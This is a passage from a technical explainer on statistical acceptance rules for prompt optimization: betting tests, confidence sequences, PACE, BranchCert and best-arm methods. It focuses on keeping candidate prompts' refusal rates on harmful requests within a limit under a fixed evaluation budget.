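If the true failure rate is exactly 3%, the average multiplier is 0.97 × (0.99/0.97) + 0.03 × (0.01/0.03) = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses money on average. Ville's inequality states that if wealth starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average, the probability of it ever reaching 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler stops after reaching 20 dollars. If this happened more than 5% of the time, the gambler's average final wealth would exceed the starting dollar, which is impossible in a fair or losing game.

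With α = 5%, the developer can pass the candidate as soon as wealth reaches 20. A perfect candidate reaches 20 after 147 requests, almost the same number as in Wald's test, because the wealth is the inverse of Wald's ratio. Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of a false pass is at most 5%, whereas Wald's limits of 19 and 1/19 control the error rates only approximately. The developer can also give up on a candidate at any time, for any reason, without increasing the chance of a false pass.

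The gambler can also choose the next bet after seeing earlier results. Zhou and colleagues use this to audit a system by searching for the kind of input on which it performs worst. They test two null hypotheses at once: that the system meets a performance threshold on every sufficiently common kind of input, and that the auditor's search will find one on which it doesn't. Some of their tests reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. With the bet above, 20 harmful requests could show that a candidate is unsafe but could never certify it. Zhou and colleagues also warn that passing a weak auditor's test does not establish that a system is safe in general.

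To cover a whole search, the developer can raise the wealth each candidate must reach to pass. With 100 candidates, raising it from 20 to 2,000 keeps the chance of any false pass to at most 5%, provided that each candidate is tested on new requests. A perfect candidate then needs 373 requests instead of 147. The requests must be new because a betting test corrects for repeated looks at one candidate's results, but not for a search that has adapted to the safety set.

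### Intervals that remain valid while testing continues

Betting can also produce a confidence interval that the developer may check after every request. The method runs a separate bet against each possible failure rate and keeps the rates whose bets have not reached 20. The intervals, called a confidence sequence, have a 95% chance of all containing the true rate. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that an ordinary interval has 95% coverage only at a sample size chosen in advance. They used older models' results to pick informative questions for a new model, but plain random sampling sometimes worked better.

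*CELEUS* (2026) applies confidence sequences to a large pool of test examples. It uses a smaller model's answers to predict which examples will be informative, labels those first, and corrects for the uneven sampling. In a simulation, stopping once the interval was narrow enough caused intervals from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, to miss the true value 16.1% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Intervals from CELEUS missed it 2.1% of the time. On three classification tasks, CELEUS needed 54–62% fewer labelled examples than a standard betting method to get an interval five percentage points wide.

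Two features of CELEUS limit its savings on refusal checks. It runs the tested model on the whole pool before choosing what to label, so it reduces grading but not model runs. It also widens the interval to account for differences between the pool and the wider population. With the settings in the experiments, the pool would need about 21,900 harmful requests to reduce this widening to one percentage point on each side.

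### PACE: deciding whether to keep an edit

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, June 2026) introduced betting tests to prompt search. Its method, Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation, replaces the usual "greedy" rule, which keeps any edit that raises the score.

1. A language model proposes an edit to the current prompt. The wealth starts at 1.
2. The program runs both prompts on the same problem. If both answers are right or both are wrong, it moves on to the next problem.
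3. If only the candidate is right (a win), it multiplies the wealth by 1.5. If only the current prompt is right (a loss), it multiplies the wealth by 0.5.
4. It accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the problems run out first, it keeps the current prompt.

In general, the update is

wealth ← wealth × [1 + λ(2w − 1)]

where w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and λ is the share of the wealth at stake, here one half. If the candidate is no better, wins are at most as likely as losses, so the wealth can't grow on average. A candidate with no losses needs eight wins, since 1.5⁷ is 17 and 1.5⁸ is 26. McNemar's test needs only five, but it allows only one look.

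ZayxShawn tested PACE with Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, mostly on school mathematics. Each decision used the same 40 problems, and a separate audit used 120. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and the search could make a large gain by removing it. In the other, no large gain was available, and the model's random sampling made the scores noisy. The reported results are averages over three to five runs.

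| Experiment and model | Greedy: edits kept | Greedy: share that didn't help | Greedy: change in accuracy | PACE: edits kept | PACE: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points | 1.0 | +57 points |
| Harmful instruction, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points | 1.0 | +74 points |
| No large gain, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points | 0.3 | 0 points |
| No large gain, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points | 0.3 | −1 point |
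| No large gain, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 points | 0.0 | 0 points |

PACE found the planted improvement in every run and kept almost no other edits. In the 1.5B runs with the harmful instruction, it used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance because it could stop early. But a fixed-size paired test had nearly the same results in both experiments, so the experiments are stronger evidence for testing significance before accepting an edit than for betting. PACE's 20-point advantage over greedy acceptance in the 3B model is within the variation between runs.

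The planted improvement was also easy to detect. On 40 problems, eight more wins than losses is a gain of 20 points, and removing the harmful instruction raised the score by far more. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault that lowered the score by about 18 points, greedy acceptance recovered all 18 and PACE recovered 14.

The 5% guarantee applies to each candidate separately. If a search tests 100 candidates that are no better than the current prompt, PACE may accept up to five on average. The guarantee also assumes that the candidates have not adapted to the test problems, but ZayxShawn reused the same 40 problems throughout each run. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover this adaptation and relies on the experiments instead.

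### Restating the bet for refusals

PACE's null hypothesis is that the candidate is not better on the task. Rejecting it provides no evidence about refusals, so PACE can accept a candidate that gains accuracy because it complies with more requests. In *TAME*, a framework for comparing acceptance rules, Hamm and Zhang (2026) classify PACE as a rule with no separate check on each task category. They give refusing harmful requests as an example of a category that needs one.

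Running PACE unchanged on harmful requests doesn't solve the problem, because a candidate would pass only with evidence that it refuses more often than the current prompt. A candidate that gives the same result as the current prompt on every request would never pass, because ties leave its wealth at 1.

The developer needs a bet against the null hypothesis of a non-inferiority test, that the candidate's refusal rate is lower than the current prompt's by at least the margin m. For each request, let d be −1 for a new failure, +1 for a repair and 0 if both prompts give the same result. The update becomes

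wealth ← wealth × [1 + λ(d + m)]

Under the null hypothesis, d averages at most −m, so the multiplier averages at most 1 and Ville's inequality applies. Ties now count in the candidate's favour. With a margin of two percentage points and λ = 0.5, the multipliers are as follows.

| Result on one request | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Same result with both prompts | 1.01 |
| Repair | 1.51 |
| New failure | 0.51 |

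A candidate that always gives the same result as the current prompt passes after 302 requests, and each new failure adds about 68 more. If the prompts are equally safe but give different results on 2% of requests, the betting test takes about 420 requests on average, while the fixed-size test needs about 310 for 80% power. The betting test therefore saves requests mainly by dropping bad candidates early, and may not need fewer to certify good ones.

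In the earlier example with 200 requests, the candidate had four new failures, one repair and 195 ties. Its wealth would be

1.01¹⁹⁵ × 0.51⁴ × 1.51 ≈ 0.71

This is far below 20, so the developer would keep the current prompt or run more requests. Unlike someone who extends an ordinary test, the developer can continue without increasing the chance of a false pass, as long as the new requests come from the same population and the developer sets each bet before seeing its result.

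### Do stricter rules improve the final prompt?

The later study by Hu and Tang gives reason to doubt that PACE's benefits extend to whole searches. They tested PACE itself only on single decisions, each with new items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average PACE decision raised it by 0.02, mostly because PACE rarely accepted anything. With 128 items, greedy decisions raised accuracy by 0.50 points on average and PACE decisions by 0.43.

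Hu and Tang also tried a different betting test in a few exploratory full runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On TREC with 16 items, the betting test accepted no edits, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 items, the betting test gained 16.0 points and greedy acceptance gained 17.8. On Banking77, greedy acceptance lost 5.4 points with 16 items and 3.6 with 64, while the betting test lost nothing because it never changed the prompt.

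The main study didn't include a betting test, but its results for McNemar's test show a similar trade-off. Across the four settings with 16 items, greedy acceptance kept 69 edits, 19 of which lowered accuracy on new items, while McNemar's test kept three, none of which did. But on TREC, the final prompts from McNemar's test were worse than those from greedy acceptance, by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 points with the larger one.

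Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, reached a more favourable conclusion. SAGE is a gate for agents that edit their own written instructions. It uses a fixed-size paired test and limits the share of previously solved problems that an edit may break. Across five benchmarks and four models, it had a higher final score than greedy acceptance in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average. However, the developers tuned its thresholds on held-out data and reported one score per setting with no measure of variation, and the guarantee again covers only single comparisons.

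These studies differ in tasks, models and kinds of edit, so they don't settle whether strict acceptance rules lead to better final prompts. All of them measure task performance, but a developer using a refusal gate might reasonably accept a smaller task gain to avoid a harmful edit.

### BranchCert: one decision for a whole batch

PACE compares one candidate at a time with the current prompt. If an optimizer proposes eight candidates in a round, testing each separately with PACE can require running the current prompt on the same requests eight times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues introduced BranchCert in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* in November 2026. It makes one decision for the whole batch and runs the current prompt to get each result only once.

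BranchCert uses a table with a row for the current prompt, a row for each candidate and a column for each task. Filling one cell takes one run. The developer sets a required gain on some tasks and can require no loss, or at most a small loss, on other "control" tasks, which could include harmful requests. BranchCert goes through the table in random order. It stops when the results are sufficient to accept a specific candidate or to conclude that none qualifies, or when the budget runs out. As in the other betting tests, the developer can check the results after every run.

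After the first round, BranchCert also uses results from earlier rounds to predict how each candidate will differ from the current prompt on each task. It then bets only on the part of the difference that the prediction misses. Good predictions reduce the number of runs, and bad ones increase it without affecting the error guarantee.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this on six recorded searches in which Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own instructions. Each search had eight rounds of eight candidates. A candidate had to gain at least two points on 1,500 mathematics problems and lose no more than two on 1,500 general-knowledge questions. A full table had 27,000 cells. BranchCert read an average of 19.4% of them (about 5,200), compared with 23.2% without the predictions. All 384 replays, which used different random orders, gave the same verdict as the full table.

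For comparison, a gate modelled on GEPA accepted the first candidate that beat the current prompt on three tasks without a loss on a small control batch. In 57.8% of replays, it accepted a candidate that didn't qualify. With 30 tasks instead of three, this rose to 77.1%, probably because ties, which the gate rejects, are less common in larger batches.

The savings depend on how clearly the candidates differ from the model they have to beat. On public test results for existing models, where the accuracies were close, BranchCert read about 38% of the table.

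### Sharing the error across rounds

Unlike PACE, BranchCert has a guarantee for the whole search. It divides a total error of 5% among the rounds, giving round r a share of

0.05 / (1.645 × r²)

These shares add up to 5% even if the search never ends. The first round gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the eighth 0.047%. BranchCert uses half of each share to limit wrong acceptances and divides that half among the candidates. With eight candidates, the wealth needed for acceptance rises from about 526 in the first round to about 33,700 in the eighth. This requires only a moderate amount of extra testing because wealth can grow exponentially, and results from earlier rounds help offset this increase.

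The guarantee still holds when the same tasks are reused because BranchCert predicts only the verdict that the developer would get by filling in the whole table. Earlier rounds can influence which candidates appear, but once a round begins, its table is fixed and the only randomness comes from the new reading order.

### A fixed set of requests

For the same reason, BranchCert doesn't certify how a prompt will handle future requests. In every round of the earlier example with 100 kinds of harmful request, BranchCert would correctly find no loss on the safety set, even though refusals were weakening on other requests. In the experiments by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, the gains did carry over to new tasks, although the certificate doesn't guarantee this. Scores improved by an average of 4.9 points on 500 new mathematics problems and 0.4 points on 500 new general-knowledge questions.

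The table also records only one reply per cell. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues reran one round at temperature zero, about 6% of the results changed. A request that BranchCert recorded as refused in an earlier round may therefore produce a failure when a user sends it.

Strict no-loss requirements also remove most of the reduction in requests read when failures are rare. Suppose a safety set has 300 requests and the candidate fails one more than the current prompt. A check that reads the set in random order must read 285 requests to have a 95% chance of finding that failure. If the developer tolerates a loss of two points, or six requests, the smallest violation is seven extra failures, and reading about 104 requests gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. BranchCert needs more than this because it divides its error among candidates and rounds.

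A tolerance measured against the current prompt also allows the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. Hamm and Zhang prove that comparing each category with its starting level, or with its best level so far, limits the total loss however many edits the search accepts. They tested this in 30 runs of a prompt-editing search on reasoning puzzles. Without a category check, 13 runs lost a category at some point while average accuracy rose. An audit of only the final prompt would have missed all 13 losses, which matters if a product uses each accepted prompt immediately. With either comparison, no run lost a category.

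## Dividing a limited budget between search and safety checks

Sending more harmful requests to one candidate prompt leaves fewer for the others. Suppose a developer has 50 candidates and can make 15,000 safety calls, where a call is one reply to one harmful request. The developer wants the prompt with the best task score among those with a true failure rate below 1%, and accepts at most a 5% chance of returning a prompt above that limit.

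### Two ways to spend 15,000 calls

The equal plan tests every candidate on 300 requests. The two-stage plan first screens each candidate on 50 requests, which uses 2,500 calls, and drops every candidate that fails any of them. The five remaining candidates with the best task scores become finalists, and each is tested on 2,500 new requests. Under both plans, the developer returns the passing candidate with the best task score, or keeps the current prompt if none passes.

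The equal plan always returns nothing, because no candidate can meet the developer's standard. A clean result on 300 requests would be enough to certify a single candidate, but with 50 candidates the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each to 0.1%, which requires 688 clean requests. The developer could skip the correction and accept any clean result, but if all 50 candidates were just above the limit and their errors were independent, at least one would pass 92% of the time.

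The two-stage plan needs a correction only for the five finalists, because the developer chooses them without looking at the final requests. The developer tests each finalist at the 1% level, which allows up to 13 failures in 2,500 requests. A finalist whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 0.6% chance of passing, so the chance of any false pass is at most about 3%.

| True failure rate | Equal plan: clean on 300 | Two-stage plan: clean on the 50-request screen | Two-stage plan: finalist passes |
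|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 78% | 63% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 61% | 0.6% |
| 1.2% | 2.7% | 55% | 0.04% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 36% | nearly 0% |

The equal plan discards 78% of candidates whose failure rate is half the permitted rate. The two-stage plan's final check discards 37% of such candidates, but that plan also leaves out every survivor that doesn't get one of the five places.

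The outcome for the whole pool depends on which candidates have the best task scores. Suppose that 35 safe candidates fail 0.5% of the time and 15 unsafe ones fail 2% of the time, with independent errors. The next table covers the case where task scores are unrelated to safety and the case where all 15 unsafe candidates outscore all the safe ones. The last row shows the two-stage plan changed to a 100-request screen and four finalists, which also uses 15,000 calls.

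| Plan | Scores unrelated: returns unsafe prompt | Scores unrelated: returns nothing | Unsafe score best: returns unsafe prompt | Unsafe score best: returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, no correction | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 3.4% | under 0.1% |
| Equal, corrected | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50-request screen, five finalists | under 0.1% | 2% | under 0.1% | 77% |
| 100-request screen, four finalists | under 0.1% | 1% | under 0.1% | 21% |

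The uncorrected equal plan does well here because 300 requests are usually enough to detect a 2% failure rate. It does much worse when failure rates are closer to the limit. If the 15 unsafe candidates failed on 1.2% of requests and scored best, the plan would return one of them 33% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for the original two-stage plan. A developer who doesn't know the true rates can't assume that unsafe candidates will be easy to detect.

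The two-stage plan has a different weakness, which appears when unsafe candidates have the best task scores. About five of the 15 pass a 50-request screen, and they often take all the final places. The final check then rejects them all, and the developer keeps the current prompt after using 15,000 calls. Doubling the screen to 100 requests prevents most of these failures.

Testing the finalists one at a time helps even more. The developer starts with the finalist that has the best task score, drops each finalist as soon as it has too many failures, and stops at the first one that passes. This is a simpler form of early stopping than Wald's test. If the developer plans for up to ten finalists, each may have at most 12 failures, and an unsafe candidate reaches its thirteenth after about 650 requests on average. A finalist with a failure rate of 0.5% passes 52% of the time instead of 63%, but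 the same budget covers more finalists. With the 50-request screen, the chance of returning no candidate falls from 77% to about 11%.

However, the two-stage plan needs 2,550 harmful requests, more than any public suite in Kaur's audit contains, while the equal plan can reuse the same 300 for every candidate. If good requests are scarcer than calls, the developer may have to accept a looser limit.

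### Why the final requests stay unseen

The final requests are an audit set, so the correction for five finalists is valid only if nothing about these requests affects the search. The developer can't even use them to break a tie between candidates or run them early to check progress.

*Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (Zhang, Fiez and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same division for experiments on websites. An exploration phase picks the most promising new version, and a separate test compares it with the current one on every measure. The researchers add the second phase because the first phase's error rate is usually unknown and can be large.

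An example from Zhang, Fiez and colleagues shows how a weak second phase can go wrong. Version 1 is slightly better than the current page on two measures. Version 2 is much better on one and slightly worse on the other, which is very noisy. With 100 observations and a lenient standard, version 2 passes on both measures 30% of the time, compared with 19% for version 1. They therefore rank each version by its weakest measure during exploration. If refusals are the noisy measure and task accuracy is the clear one, version 2 resembles an unsafe candidate with a high task score.

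### Best-arm identification

The two-stage plan is a simple case of a general strategy of testing every option a little, then testing those still in contention more. Statisticians picture the problem as a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts. In best-arm identification, the player tries to find the machine with the highest average, however much money the search loses. For prompts, each candidate is an arm and each scored reply is a pull. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) traces the statistical work back to 1954, when Bechhofer asked how to pick an option with a stated probability of being within a small distance of the best.

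Sequential halving, a popular method for a fixed budget, divides the budget equally among several phases. In each phase, it tests all remaining candidates equally and then drops the worse half. With 50 candidates and 15,000 calls, there are six phases of 2,500 calls. The 50 candidates get 50 calls each, then 25 get 100, 13 get 192, seven get 357, four get 625 and two get 1,250.

By the end of halving, the last two candidates have each received about 2,570 requests, but only the final 1,250 provide an unbiased check, because the earlier results were used to choose which candidates stayed. With two finalists and a 1% limit, a candidate can fail at most five of those 1,250 requests and still pass. Halving uses more of the requests for search and leaves fewer for this check, so a candidate that fails 0.5% of the time passes 41% of the time, compared with 63% in the original two-stage plan.

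Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to prompts in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, calling the approach TRIPLE. They tested sequential halving and a method that can drop a prompt after any call. With 30 prompts and 150 calls to GPT-3.5, the two methods chose prompts that were 15% and 12% more accurate, respectively, in relative terms, than those chosen by testing every prompt equally. With Llama 2, the gains were 15% and 16%. These figures are averages over 12 tasks chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard.

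The advantage shrank as the budget grew. The second method's gain was 9.7% at ten calls per prompt, and all the methods did about equally well at 30. Shi and colleagues measured only task accuracy, where 30 examples can separate a good prompt from a poor one. Failure rates of 0.5% and 2% are much harder to tell apart, so 300 requests per candidate is still a small budget for checking refusals.

With 30 prompts and 150 calls, the first phase of halving tests each prompt on a single question before dropping the worse half. A prompt that fails to refuse 2% of harmful requests will still pass a one-question safety check 98% of the time, so a phase this short would drop candidates almost at random with respect to safety.

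TRIPLE also has versions that use numerical summaries of the prompts' wording, so that a result for one prompt informs the estimates for similar ones. These versions can choose among 150 prompts with 100 calls. Sharing results this way is riskier for refusals, because prompts with equally harmless wording can lead to opposite replies, as two did in Zollo and colleagues' roller-coaster example.

Later optimizers use related methods. *CAPO* (2025) uses racing, which compares candidates after each batch of examples and drops those that are clearly behind. *GAAPO* (2025) offers optional successive halving and warns that noisy results on small subsets can remove good prompts very early. *HERO* (2026), an optimizer for program generation, first compares four candidates with the current prompt on the same 50 examples, then gives two more batches of 50 to the candidates that most need them. After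 five rounds, it runs a second race among the saved prompts, using no more than 75% of the budget needed to test them all in full. These descriptions concern task performance, so a developer would have to add the refusal check.

### The best score under a safety limit

Ranking candidates is enough to find the best task score, but finding the best candidate that meets a safety limit also requires determining whether each contender meets it. The contenders with the best scores may be the ones that violate the limit.

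*Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (Mukherjee and Moharir, 2026) studies the search for the option with the highest average among those whose attributes are all above a threshold. The search can go wrong by rejecting the best acceptable option, choosing a worse acceptable one, or accepting a "risky arm", which has a competitive average but misses the threshold on some attribute.

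One simulation tested the FCSR method on ten options, with a threshold of 0.5 for each attribute. Nine options average 0.74 but are unacceptable because one attribute is at 0.49. Only the tenth, which averages 0.70, is acceptable. FCSR found it more often than equal testing, ordinary elimination or a two-stage plan that tested all the options and then focused on a shortlist. When every option was acceptable, ordinary elimination did slightly better because FCSR had spent part of its budget checking the threshold.

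FCSR reserves 20% of its budget for attributes that appear to be below the threshold. It keeps testing such an attribute until its average rises above the threshold or the reserve runs out. This helps prevent good options from being rejected because of unlucky early results, but for a refusal check it resembles extending a failed test until the candidate passes. FCSR can return nothing if the last option appears unacceptable, but a developer who used it on prompts would still need a separate final check to limit false passes.

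*Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends TRIPLE in this direction. Its method, GENSEC, ranks the prompts that appear to meet the constraint by task score, and ranks the rest below them by how close they come to meeting it. It then drops prompts from the bottom and repeats. The paper names safety as a possible constraint, but tests the method on choosing prompts for summarizing news articles, with a constraint on brevity.

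With 100 prompts and a large enough budget, GENSEC recovered more than 80% of the best permitted prompt's score in one setting and more than 90% in another. Testing all prompts equally recovered 20–50%. The scoring counted a prompt as acceptable if it reached 90% of the required brevity score. Under the same rule, a 99% refusal requirement would admit a prompt that refuses only 89.1% of harmful requests. GENSEC also assumes that at least one prompt meets the limit and always returns a prompt, so it can't replace a safety check that can reject every prompt.

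Guarantees are generally harder to make with a fixed budget. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) notes that a search can't reliably maintain confidence intervals when the number of samples is fixed. The methods above instead aim for a low probability of choosing the wrong option, but that probability depends on how much the options differ, which the developer doesn't know.

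### Protecting the search itself

FCSR and GENSEC apply their safety constraint only to the prompt they return, so they may test unsafe options many times during the search. Other methods require every test to be safe. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) considers a trial of several drugs in which researchers start each drug at a dose they know to be safe and raise it only when the results show that a higher dose is safe too. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) shows that keeping every test safe requires extra samples, because the search must begin with a period of cautious exploration.

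Most refusal checks don't need this protection. If a candidate prompt leads the model to write malware in a closed test, the developer can delete the reply. Protection is needed if the optimizer tries candidates on real users, or if an agent under test can send emails or spend money. The drug-trial method doesn't carry over easily, because it relies on a drug getting steadily stronger and less safe as the dose rises, and prompts have no equivalent of a dose. A developer can instead block the agent's access to real tools during testing, or show users only prompts that have passed the final check.

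### Choosing informative requests

A developer can also try to learn more from each call, for example by choosing requests that reveal differences between candidate prompts. These could include requests that a prompt starts to fail when it is deliberately weakened.

*Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of task examples. Its method, IPOMP, groups the examples by meaning and picks some from each group, along with pairs that differ as much as possible. During the search, it replaces some of the examples on which the candidate prompts' results rise and fall together with very different ones. With 20 examples, IPOMP improved accuracy by 1.6–3.1% over the best alternative and cut the variation between runs by at least half, with less than 1% more computation.

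On a safety set, this rule could remove the wrong requests. If every candidate so far has refused all the weapons requests, they look redundant, but the next candidate may be the first to fail them. The set also changes during the search, so failure rates from different rounds aren't comparable. Chosen requests are useful for the screen, where the developer only has to find bad candidates. The final check needs a random sample from the population that the limit covers.

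### Oversampling and reweighting

Another way is to send more requests from the categories where failures are likely, then weight the results to match the real mix. If category h makes up a share W of the population and x of its n requests fail, the estimate is

overall failure rate = Σ Wₕ × xₕ / nₕ

Suppose that fraud makes up 10% of harmful requests, and that a candidate prompt fails 8% of fraud requests and 0.2% of the rest, for an overall failure rate of 0.98%. The estimate of that overall rate is most precise when each category's share of the test is proportional to Wₕ√[pₕ(1 − pₕ)], where Wₕ is the category's share of harmful requests and pₕ is its failure rate. Fraud then gets 40% of the test requests, and this allocation needs about 53% fewer requests than random sampling to reach the same precision.

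The saving disappears if the weights are wrong. If fraud actually makes up 20% of harmful requests after release, the true failure rate is 1.76%, but the estimate stays near 0.98% no matter how many requests the developer adds.

Oversampling a known weak spot helps a developer measure failures there, but it can make a candidate that rarely fails harder to certify. With 1,000 random requests and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.30%. If 403 of the 1,000 requests concern fraud, which makes up 10% of the population, only 597 cover the other 90%, and the bound rises to 0.45%.

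*Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the test results to determine the categories. It repeatedly groups similar test examples, finds the group that adds most to the uncertainty, and tests another example from it. With GPT-4o on three public benchmarks, it needed 20–40% fewer examples for similar accuracy. Given how often its intervals missed the true value in the *CELEUS* simulation, a developer shouldn't rely on that reduction for a safety limit without checking the intervals on simulated rare failures.

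### Reusing the current prompt's responses

To rule out a drop in refusal rate from the current prompt, the developer must also run that prompt on the final requests. Rerunning it for each of five finalists would leave 1,250 requests per comparison from the 12,500 calls, while running it once and storing the replies leaves 2,083. If a finalist and the current prompt differ in whether they refuse on 2% of requests, and there is no true drop, a test corrected for five finalists has 80% power to rule out a drop of about 1.3 points with 1,250 requests, or about 1.0 point with 2,083. BranchCert stores the current prompt's results in the same way.

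Every comparison uses the same stored replies, so all the comparisons share the same random error. If the current prompt happened to fail a few extra requests on that run, all five finalists look safer by comparison. The Bonferroni correction allows for this shared error, but it can't correct for stored replies that came from an older version of the model. The developer can rerun a small sample of the requests to check whether the model has changed.

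Reuse seems to improve task scores as well. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested BudgetAPO, an optimizer that compares all candidates on one fixed set of examples. When they drew a new set at each step and scored the current prompt again, average accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Part of the benefit comes from the calls that reuse saves.

If the prompts can't share requests, the current prompt should get more calls than any candidate, because its result enters every comparison. When all prompts have similar variance, the allocation rule of Zhang, Fiez and colleagues gives the current prompt √K times as many calls as each of K candidates, or about 2.2 times for five candidates.

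### More search or larger checks

Smaller checks allow a longer search. With a budget of 250 calls, BudgetAPO can run 11 rounds if it scores each candidate on ten examples, but only four if it uses 25. GEPA likewise ran with a selection set of only 16 items in Hu and Tang's experiments. Large early checks can prevent any progress. At 250 calls, Liu and colleagues found that GEPA returned its starting prompt in 86% of runs, compared with 13% for BudgetAPO, mainly because GEPA's first validation pass can use several hundred calls.

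BudgetAPO sets the number of examples from the noise in the task. It scores the starting prompt on 16 examples, calculates the standard deviation σ, and uses

number of examples = (σ / τ)²

where τ is the desired standard error, 10 points by default. The result must lie between 10 and 30. Replacing this rule with a fixed 20 examples lowered average accuracy by 1.8 points, mostly because of one task.

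If applied unchanged to refusals, the rule would produce the smallest check where a large one is needed. At a failure rate of 2%, individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.14, so the formula gives two requests, which the lower limit raises to ten. To distinguish failure rates about one percentage point apart, the developer would need a standard error closer to 0.3 percentage points, which takes about 2,200 requests by the same formula.

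Extra search has diminishing returns, which favors testing fewer candidates. If true task scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 25 candidates scores 3.9 points above the average, the best of 50 scores 4.5 above and the best of 100 scores 5.0 above. These figures assume perfect measurement, so the real gains are smaller. Cutting the pool from 50 to 25 therefore lowers accuracy by about half a point, but allows the screen to double from 50 to 100 requests per candidate without increasing the total. This estimate ignores the possibility that later rounds build on earlier ones, which can make a long search more valuable.

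The best split between search and safety checks depends mostly on how task scores relate to safety. If unsafe candidates are rare or score no better than others, a small safety check will leave enough safe finalists, and extra calls are better used for search. If the instructions that raise task scores also weaken refusals, a longer search with small safety checks will mostly add unsafe prompts to the finalists.

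The best split also depends on the failure rate of typical good candidates. If it is around 0.1%, a final check of 1,000 requests with two permitted failures passes 92% of them, and the developer can move 7,500 of the 12,500 final calls to the search. If it is around 0.5%, the same check passes only 12%. A pilot on a few early candidates, using requests kept out of the final check, can give rough estimates of both the relation and the rate.

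The choice also depends on when prompts reach users. If only the final prompt reaches them, the last check can catch a false pass from the screen. If the product adopts each accepted prompt immediately, each one needs a check as large as the final one, and 15,000 calls are enough for only six checks of 2,500 requests.
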